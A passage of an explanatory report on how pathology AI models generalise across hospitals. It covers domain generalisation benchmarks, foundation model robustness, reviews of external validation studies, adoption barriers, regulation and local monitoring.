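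The ranking therefore depends mostly on HISTOPANTUM, where 20 of the 26 algorithms beat ordinary training. ARM beat ordinary training there by 0.110, far more than the variation between runs. Without HISTOPANTUM, ordinary training would rank fifth instead of 17th, and ARM would rank below it.

The HISTOPANTUM gains also vanish when the training set shrinks. With only 3% of the tiles, ordinary training's score rose from 0.776 to 0.873, and none of the 26 algorithms beat it. On the other two tasks, its score fell with less data, as expected. One possible explanation is that the network learned details of particular slides during long training on the full HISTOPANTUM set, which adds many more tiles but few if any new slides. The extra penalties in the specialised algorithms may have limited this. Stopping earlier might have done the same, but the researchers chose the stopping point based on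 tiles from the training domains, which would not reveal the problem.

The lead of self-supervised pretraining is also partly an artefact, because its network had learned from TCGA slides, the source of HISTOPANTUM. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. The cleanest evidence for pretraining comes from the small Camelyon17 sample, which has no such overlap. Pretraining scored 0.932 there, compared with 0.858 for ordinary training. On the small mitosis sample, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

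Zamanitajeddin and colleagues recommend starting from a network pretrained on pathology images, adding stain augmentation, and trying specialised algorithms only if the result is still inadequate. This advice is more reliable than the exact ranking of the methods. A master's thesis (Sheikh, 2025) also supports it. In that study, augmentation raised the score of ordinary training on Camelyon17 from 85.3% to 91.3%, higher than that of HYPO, a specialised algorithm.

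### Twelve foundation models under perturbation

The Warwick benchmark left out the newer foundation models because they were too different in size from its ResNet-50. Another Warwick team tested them two years later. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, put linear probes on twelve frozen foundation models and two ResNets, and applied eleven kinds of image change on four datasets. For each kind of change, software searched for the version that harmed the model most, within a limit that the researchers gradually raised. They summarised the result as

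PPI = ∫₀¹ AUC(τ) dτ

where τ is the limit, scaled from 0 to 1. The index is thus the average AUC over all strengths of the change. It mixes robustness with accuracy, because a model that is poor on clean images also gets a low score.

Noise, brightness and compression changes lowered scores the most, to about 0.4–0.6. Scores were 0.6–0.75 for stain changes and 0.8–1.0 for blur, rotation, cropping and zoom. An average below 0.5 is worse than chance, which is possible because the search selects changes that mislead the model. Ordinary differences between scanners are not selected this way, so these scores are a worst case.

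The foundation models were more robust than the ResNets. Robustness increased with model size but levelled off beyond roughly 300 to 600 million parameters, and the three models with more than a billion did no better than Virchow2 and UNI2. The effect of size is hard to isolate because there are only twelve models, and they also differ in training data and method.

Phikon-v2 and EXAONEPath were among the most robust models in this test, but in earlier tests they were among the best at recognising the source hospital, and Phikon-v2 has a very low PathoROB index. A model can evidently tolerate distorted images and still strongly encode the source hospital, so passing one kind of robustness test is weak evidence about the other.

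Yajnik and colleagues also tested larger shifts without using hospital labels. They grouped similar embeddings into five clusters within each class, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so that the test tiles looked unlike the training tiles. Compared with random folds, the average fall in AUC ranged from 0.02 to 0.23 across datasets. The largest fall was on PanNuke, but part of it reflects an inflated baseline, because random folds can put the same patient in both the training and test sets. AUC fell by about 0.07 for Virchow2, UNI2 and the H-Optimus models, and by up to 0.36 for some ResNets and smaller models. Accuracy again stopped improving with model size. Yajnik and colleagues mention a slight decline beyond 600 million parameters, but their margin of error includes no decline.

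More labelled data from the training hospital does not reliably help either. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, trained probes on eight encoders at one Camelyon17 hospital and tested them at another, for all 20 ordered pairs. Extra labels generally improved calibration at the second hospital. But when Koyun applied probes trained on colorectal polyps to lymph node metastases, extra labels made them more confidently wrong. For four large models, the calibration error rose from about 0.23 with 1% of the labels to between 0.44 and 0.49 with all of them. Across the experiments, the effect changed direction at a transfer AUC of about 0.85, so extra labels seem to help only where the model already transfers fairly well.

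### Adding an invariance objective to a better encoder

The oral cancer study tested whether a specialised objective still helps when the encoder is already good. It used 1,224 images of cancerous and normal oral tissue from two Indian institutions. The researchers divided the images into five artificial centres, recoloured each with its own stain profile, and held out one centre at a time. Their objective, SICA, combines three existing ideas. It requires similar outputs for two recoloured copies of an image, much as the robustness losses did for two scans of a slide. It also mixes colour and contrast statistics between images inside the network, and aligns features within each class.

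| Encoder | Training | AUC on the held-out centre |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (photographs) | Frozen, linear probe | 0.801 |
| Vision transformer (photographs) | Frozen, linear probe | 0.854 |
| Phikon (pathology, same size) | Frozen, linear probe | 0.879 |
| Phikon | Frozen, small network with recoloured copies | 0.923 |
| Phikon | Frozen, small network with SICA | 0.934 |
| ResNet-18 | Whole network, ordinary training | 0.894 |
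| ResNet-18 | Whole network, SICA | 0.906 |

Pretraining on pathology images added 0.025 compared with training a network of the same size on photographs. Replacing the linear probe with a small network and adding recoloured copies added another 0.044, though the design does not separate the effects of these two changes. SICA then added about 0.01, as it did for the ResNet-18.

This last gain could be due to chance. SICA scored higher in 10 of 15 paired runs with each encoder, but neither result was statistically significant. At a new centre, SICA's estimated advantage over ordinary training of the ResNet-18 is 0.005, with an uncertainty range from −0.015 to 0.025. Correcting the data mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. The public archive contained 14 pairs of identical images with one copy labelled "cancer" and the other "normal". Removing these pairs and making a few smaller corrections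 raised the AUC of both methods by about 0.015.

The study also illustrates the risk of removing too much colour variation. A classifier given only colour statistics reached an AUC of 0.725, which the researchers attribute to cancerous tissue taking up more haematoxylin. Staining cancerous and normal samples in separate batches could produce the same result, and the archive has no records that would rule this out. Stain normalisation lowered the AUC from 0.894 to between 0.827 and 0.883, depending on the method, which is consistent with losing real diagnostic information.

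All these gains involve differences in colour. When the researchers trained on images at one magnification and tested at another, four times higher or lower, each of the ten algorithms averaged an AUC between 0.55 and 0.66. Phikon scored 0.573, below the 0.672 of the transformer trained on photographs. Yajnik and colleagues found that foundation models handled changes in magnification easily, but they probably tested much smaller changes.

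Finally, the researchers tested the ResNet-18 on 1,264 images from 150 patients at other institutions, taken at a higher magnification than any training image. With ordinary training, the model's AUC fell from 0.952 on in-domain data to 0.580. With SICA, it fell from 0.945 to 0.502, which is chance level. They attribute the drop more to the magnification than to the stain, although the patients, tissue preparation and cameras also differed. They did not report results for Phikon on these images, so it is unknown whether a better encoder would have generalised to them.

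## External validation and clinical use

A hospital considering a model needs to know how well the model will work on the hospital's own slides. The closest published evidence is usually an external validation study. Several reviews report that such studies are scarce, and some researchers give this as a reason few pathologists use AI.

### External tests of lung cancer models

In *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models*, Arun, Grosheva and colleagues (2025) examined models that diagnose lung cancer from images of tissue or cells. They found 239 papers on developing and validating such models, published between January 2010 and October 2024. Only about 10% described external validation, and the review included 22 studies.

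The share is small partly because researchers often publish a new method without planning to turn it into a clinical tool. Even among the 22 studies, only three gave details of the intended clinical setting, and one was explicitly for research only.

Sixteen of the studies tested subtyping, which usually means telling adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, two lung cancers that need different treatment. Arun and colleagues report average AUCs from 0.746 to 0.999, but the highest value is for a different task, recognising small cell lung cancer. The same model scored 0.952 and 0.968 on the two more common types. Nine studies gave a single AUC for separating adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, with a median of 0.917 and a range of 0.746 to 0.996.

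Eight of the 22 studies used TCGA for at least part of the external test. TCGA slides come from many hospitals, so they are more varied than slides from one clinic. But public collections sometimes share images, and Arun and colleagues warn that training a model on one collection and testing it on another may not give a fully independent test.

Patient selection was a more common weakness. Ten studies used a retrospective case-control design, in which researchers pick known cancers and controls from existing records. This tends to leave out early and ambiguous disease, which makes the model look better than it is (spectrum bias). If a model detects 98% of obvious cancers and 60% of subtle ones, its sensitivity is 94% in a study where 10% of the cancers are subtle, but 79% in a screening programme where half are, even with the same scanner and stain.

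Arun and colleagues found that no randomised trial or prospective cohort study had been completed. The only prospective study of any kind tested its model on 20 samples.

All 22 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one of five areas. The risk was high for participant selection in 86% of the studies and for image selection in 50%, mostly because the images lacked technical variety. "Unclear" often meant a paper had left out the necessary details, and only seven of the 22 authors the reviewers contacted replied. Only four studies reported sensitivity or specificity, although a model can keep its AUC on a new scanner while missing many more cancers.

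The review therefore gives good evidence that external tests of these models are rare and often weak. It cannot show how much accuracy the models lost, because it does not compare their external results with their internal ones.

### Reviews that compare internal and external results

McGenity, Clarke and colleagues (2024) included 100 studies, covering all diseases, from a June 2022 search in their meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*. Across the 48 studies they pooled, mean sensitivity was 96.3% and mean specificity was 93.3%. In 99% of the studies, they found a high or unclear risk of bias, or doubts about applicability, in at least one area.

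Models with external validation had higher mean sensitivity and specificity (95% and 92%) than models without it (91% and 87%). The two groups contain different models, and McGenity and colleagues often had detailed results only from internal tests, so the difference does not mean that models improve at new hospitals.

Li, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of deep learning for MSI-H in colorectal cancer*, pooled internal and external results separately. They covered 19 studies of models that predict microsatellite instability, the DNA repair defect that affects treatment. Some studies counted patients and others counted images:

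| Measure | Internal, by patient | External, by patient | Internal, by image | External, by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

No measure differed significantly between internal and external tests when results were analysed by patient. When they were analysed by image, specificity and AUC were significantly lower in external tests, but those external results came from only four test sets in three studies.

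Li and colleagues interpret the lower specificity as a sign of overfitting. In the per-patient results, sensitivity rose, specificity fell and the AUC hardly changed. A shift in scores relative to a fixed threshold would also produce this pattern and is a simpler explanation.

The mix of studies may matter too. Echle and colleagues' 2022 study supplied 10 of the 25 external test sets and none of the internal ones. In its largest test, on 2,098 patients, the model flagged 217 of the 224 unstable tumours, but also 779 of the 1,874 stable ones. Developers may choose a threshold that produces many false positives so that the model misses as few unstable tumours as possible.

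Whether the lower specificity matters depends on how a laboratory uses the model. If 20% of tumours are unstable, the share of positive results that are correct falls from 62% in internal tests to 44% in external ones. But only about 3% of tumours with a negative result would be unstable, the same as in internal tests. A laboratory could therefore still use the model to decide which tumours need a molecular test.

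Results for a single model at several hospitals avoid the problem of comparing different models. *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* gives such results for a common skin cancer:

| Test set | Slides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 228 | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Helsinki | 80 | 87.8% | 92.3% |
| Radboud, Netherlands | 316 | 80.7% | 99.0% |

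At Radboud, the model missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The average change for microsatellite instability was the opposite, so developers cannot choose one adjustment in advance that would suit every new hospital.

Foundation models also lose accuracy at external hospitals. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) compares 16 encoders at one internal and one external hospital. Every encoder had a lower AUC at the external hospital. The average drop was 0.13, ranging from 0.10 for Virchow2 to 0.18 for Hibou-L. The hospitals differed in their patients as well as their slides, so the drop cannot be attributed to scanning and staining alone.

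Some models lose little or no accuracy on external data. In *Deep learning for multiclass tumor cell detection in histopathology slides*, one detector of gastric cancer cells had an F1 of 0.35 on internal data and 0.43 on external data, and another had 0.32 and 0.30. Neither difference was significant, but both detectors were inaccurate on both internal and external data.

*Integrating Genomics, Radiomics, and Pathomics in Oncology*, a review of models that combine several kinds of data, describes a generalisation gap as common when researchers do test models externally. The size of the gap is often uncertain because the external tests are small. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Pathology for Molecular Classification of Endometrial Cancer* cites a study whose two external groups had 35 and 83 patients.

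### Evidence for commercial products

Companies have more reason than academic researchers to test their models at other hospitals. In *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology*, Matthews, McGenity and colleagues (2024) looked for published tests of every product that analyses H&E slides and had approval for sale in Europe or Great Britain by September 2023. They found 26 such products from 15 companies.

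Only 11 of the 26 products on sale (42%) had a peer-reviewed external validation study, though this is a much larger share than in the lung cancer literature. Only four of the 23 publications were independent of the product's company. Seven of the 15 products with any publication were approved before their first one appeared.

External test sets usually came from one to three sources, although four products were tested on data from more than 20. About two thirds of the studies that named their scanners had used only one. Such a study can show that a product works at another hospital, but not how a different scanner would affect it. Sixteen products were available in Britain, but only two had published results on British slides.

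Companies may hold better evidence than they publish. European and British rules did not require them to release what they had submitted for approval, even as a summary.

### Does the gap keep AI out of hospitals?

In their abstract, Arun and colleagues attribute the limited use of lung cancer models "partly" to a lack of robust external validation. In their introduction, they attribute the limited use of AI for cancer diagnosis "largely" to the same lack of validation and to concerns about generalisation. They did not measure use in their review or ask laboratories why it is limited. The source they cite is a 2019 article by Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues on the challenges facing AI in medicine as a whole.

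The stronger claim depends on four premises:

- Models lose accuracy at new hospitals.
- Laboratories lack good evidence about how a particular model would perform for them.
- This is the main reason they don't use AI.
- They would use it if the evidence were better.

There is ample evidence that models lose accuracy on data from outside their training sources, and the PathoROB researchers showed that hospital-specific image features can make a classifier label an obvious cancer as normal. But the loss is not always large. The PANDA programs still averaged a kappa above 0.86 on external biopsies.

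The shortage of evidence about particular models is also well documented, both in the lung cancer review and for commercial products.

The idea that this shortage is the main reason laboratories go without AI has much less support. Bessen, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives on Reducing Barriers to the Adoption of Digital and Computational Pathology*, surveyed 63 American pathologists and laboratory managers in July 2024. Respondents whose laboratories did not use AI most often chose the lack of guideline recommendations as a barrier, followed by difficulty understanding how the algorithms work, uncertainty about payment, and inadequate clinical evidence. Those with experience of AI complained most about systems that don't work together and similar algorithms that give different results.

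These answers don't clearly separate the causes. Guideline bodies may be waiting for better external validation, and two similar algorithms may disagree because they respond differently to a laboratory's stain or scanner. The survey was also small and included only people already familiar with digital pathology, and its authors worked for a consultancy and for the drug company AstraZeneca.

Radiology models also have a generalisation gap. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers six studies, and in all of them models performed worse in external tests. In one, specificity fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients. Published evidence is no more complete for radiology products than for pathology products, since Matthews and colleagues cite a finding that 36% of radiology products had peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy.

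Radiology accounted for 76% of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved by December 2024, and pathology for less than 0.5%, according to *A quantitative study of pathologists' perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system*. Approvals do not measure use, and pathologists more often make the final diagnosis of a cancer, so mistakes may have worse consequences. Still, the comparison suggests that a generalisation gap alone does not keep AI off the market. One large difference is that radiology went digital decades ago.

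### Glass slides, money and liability

Most American pathologists still diagnose from glass slides. In a 2025 survey of 378 practice leaders, reported in the College of American Pathologists' *How Many Practices are Using Digital Pathology?* (2026), only 26% said their practice scanned slides, and 15% said it used the scans for primary diagnosis. Practices that don't use scans for primary diagnosis would have to change how they work before adding AI to their routine diagnoses, however reliable the model.

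Poor generalisation could still slow the move to digital slides indirectly, since AI is one of the benefits that might justify buying scanners. But laboratories already have other reasons to scan. In the survey by Bessen and colleagues, 75% used digital slides in meetings where specialists discuss a patient's treatment, and 62% used them for tasks such as archiving or remote consultation.

*Computational Pathology in the Era of Emerging Foundation and Agentic AI* (Da, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the costs of digitisation. A hospital that produces 3,000 slides a day may accumulate petabytes of images in about a year. American laboratories also have to keep the glass slides, which remain the legal record, so they pay for two archives. Scanner makers use their own file formats, and many hospitals need custom software to show a model's results in the viewer that pathologists already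 use.

Large laboratories may find the switch to digital pathology hardest. CAP Today's *What 10 large U.S. labs say about their digital pathology journeys* reports that all ten had problems with their IT processes. Among the six that disclosed both their case volume and the percentage they had digitized, the three with the most cases were less than 10% digital, while the three with the fewest were 80% to 100% digital.

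Payment is a further obstacle. Da and colleagues report that the United States has no permanent billing codes for AI-assisted interpretation, so a pathology department bears the cost while insurers and drug companies may receive much of the benefit. China has included AI-assisted diagnosis in the services that hospitals can bill for. In a survey by the testing company Labcorp, reported in the trade magazine CLP, 66% of pathologists named the cost of AI without reimbursement as a top barrier. In *Pathologists' user experience in the era of digital pathology*, a survey from a region where digitisation is just beginning, 76.9% cited a lack of funding for digital pathology itself.

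It is also unclear who is responsible when a model contributes to a wrong diagnosis. The doctor has traditionally been legally responsible. Da and colleagues expect liability to extend to software companies and hospitals as regulators begin to treat clinical AI as a product that can be defective.

Some models may not be useful enough. Huang, Kow and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into artificial intelligence-based digital pathology in hepatobiliary and pancreatic cancer*, see the central problem as a mismatch between what developers build and what doctors need to know. A model could perform equally well at every hospital and still produce results that no treatment decision depends on.

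There is no reliable count of how many pathologists use AI for routine diagnosis. *Practical implementation of AI in a non-academic, non-commercial Pathology laboratory* describes how an ordinary laboratory introduced AI, and the laboratory's staff knew of no earlier report of this kind. *Computational pathology in cancer diagnosis, prognosis, and prediction* describes a larger project, planned in 2023, to use a commercial breast cancer program on more than 10,000 biopsies in five English hospital trusts.

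Da and colleagues acknowledge these obstacles but still call domain shift the most critical part of the technical gap between research and clinical practice. Shift also adds to the other obstacles, because each laboratory has to test a model again when models don't work equally well everywhere. The laboratories in the survey by Bessen and colleagues needed an average of five months and 4.4 full-time staff to validate an AI tool. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the generalisation gap is one of several causes of limited clinical use, but gives little support to the claim that it is the main one.

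### Approval for particular equipment

Regulators can limit the effect of scanner differences by approving software only for the equipment on which its maker tested it. In 2017, the FDA approved the Philips IntelliSite Pathology Solution, a whole-slide imaging system, for primary diagnosis (Polit, Bahmad and colleagues, 2026, *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*). In September 2021, it authorised its first AI product for pathology slides, Paige Prostate, which helps pathologists find prostate cancer. Its maker used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Makers of later products can use a simpler route if they show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

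According to Da and colleagues, FDA authorisations often require a specific process for scanning and handling images. In practice, this ties hospitals to a few large scanner makers, such as Philips, Leica and Roche. The restriction prevents a hospital from assuming that the published accuracy applies to an untested scanner, but it makes equipment more expensive and excludes laboratories that have already bought other scanners.

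Restricting a product's approval to a named scanner removes only one source of domain shift. Two hospitals with the same scanner may still differ in staining, patients and grading conventions, and approval cannot show how the product will perform under every combination of these.

Under the old European directive, companies could certify most pathology software themselves, and 24 of the 26 products that Matthews and colleagues found had reached the market this way. A stricter regulation has applied since May 2022. It puts similar software in a higher risk class, which requires an independent body to review the evidence. Many older products can stay on sale during a transition period.

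Updates also complicate regulation, because a company that retrains its model for a new scanner has changed the product that the regulator assessed. The FDA has introduced predetermined change control plans, in which a company sets out in advance how it will manage future modifications. A plan could, for example, specify which slides the company will rescan on a new machine and how closely the results must match. *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology* (Fathima, Narendran and colleagues, 2026) presents these plans as a way to evaluate algorithms that change over time.

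### Testing and monitoring at the hospital

Arun and colleagues recommend testing a model, at a minimum, in the setting where doctors will use it. Professional guidance on how to do this is recent. Bessen and colleagues note that guidelines exist for validating whole-slide imaging and for measuring certain markers, and that the College of American Pathologists has published a concept paper on evaluating machine learning. An AI model needs to be validated separately from the imaging system, because a scan that is clear enough for a pathologist can still cause a model to make errors.

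A local test needs enough positive cases. Suppose a hospital accepts a model if it finds at least 95% of the cancers in a test set. The table gives the chance that the model passes, depending on its true sensitivity at that hospital:

| True sensitivity | 20 cancers in the test | 100 cancers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 7% | under 0.1% |

A test with 20 cancers would probably detect a model as poor as the basal cell carcinoma detector was at Radboud, but it would often pass one that misses a tenth of cancers. Collecting 100 positive cases can take a long time. If 15% of colorectal cancers have microsatellite instability, a laboratory would need about 670 consecutive patients to find 100 with it. The laboratory could take positive cases from its archive instead, but their stain may have faded, and its protocol may have changed since.

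Even a good test may not reflect later performance, because laboratories change their equipment, dyes and software. Da and colleagues therefore call for continuous monitoring and periodic audits. One method they list is to compare the distribution of a model's embeddings between sites. This method is sensitive but hard to interpret, because Henriksen and colleagues found that the scanner can be reliably identified from the embeddings. The comparison would therefore probably raise an alarm at almost any hospital with different equipment, whether or not the diagnoses had become less accurate.

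A laboratory could also track the model's average score. In the earlier example of one model on two scanners, staff could have noticed the drop without knowing any diagnoses. But the average also falls when fewer patients have the disease. Rescanning the same few slides every month would help tell these causes apart, because those slides always come from the same patients.

To measure the model's accuracy, the laboratory needs diagnoses made without it. These are harder to obtain once the model is in use, because doctors sometimes accept a program's answer over their own judgement, especially when they are short of time or inexperienced. The English hospitals that tested a prostate program avoided this problem by having pathologists record a diagnosis before consulting it. A laboratory could do the same for a random sample of cases each month, though this would take up some of the time the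 program was supposed to save.
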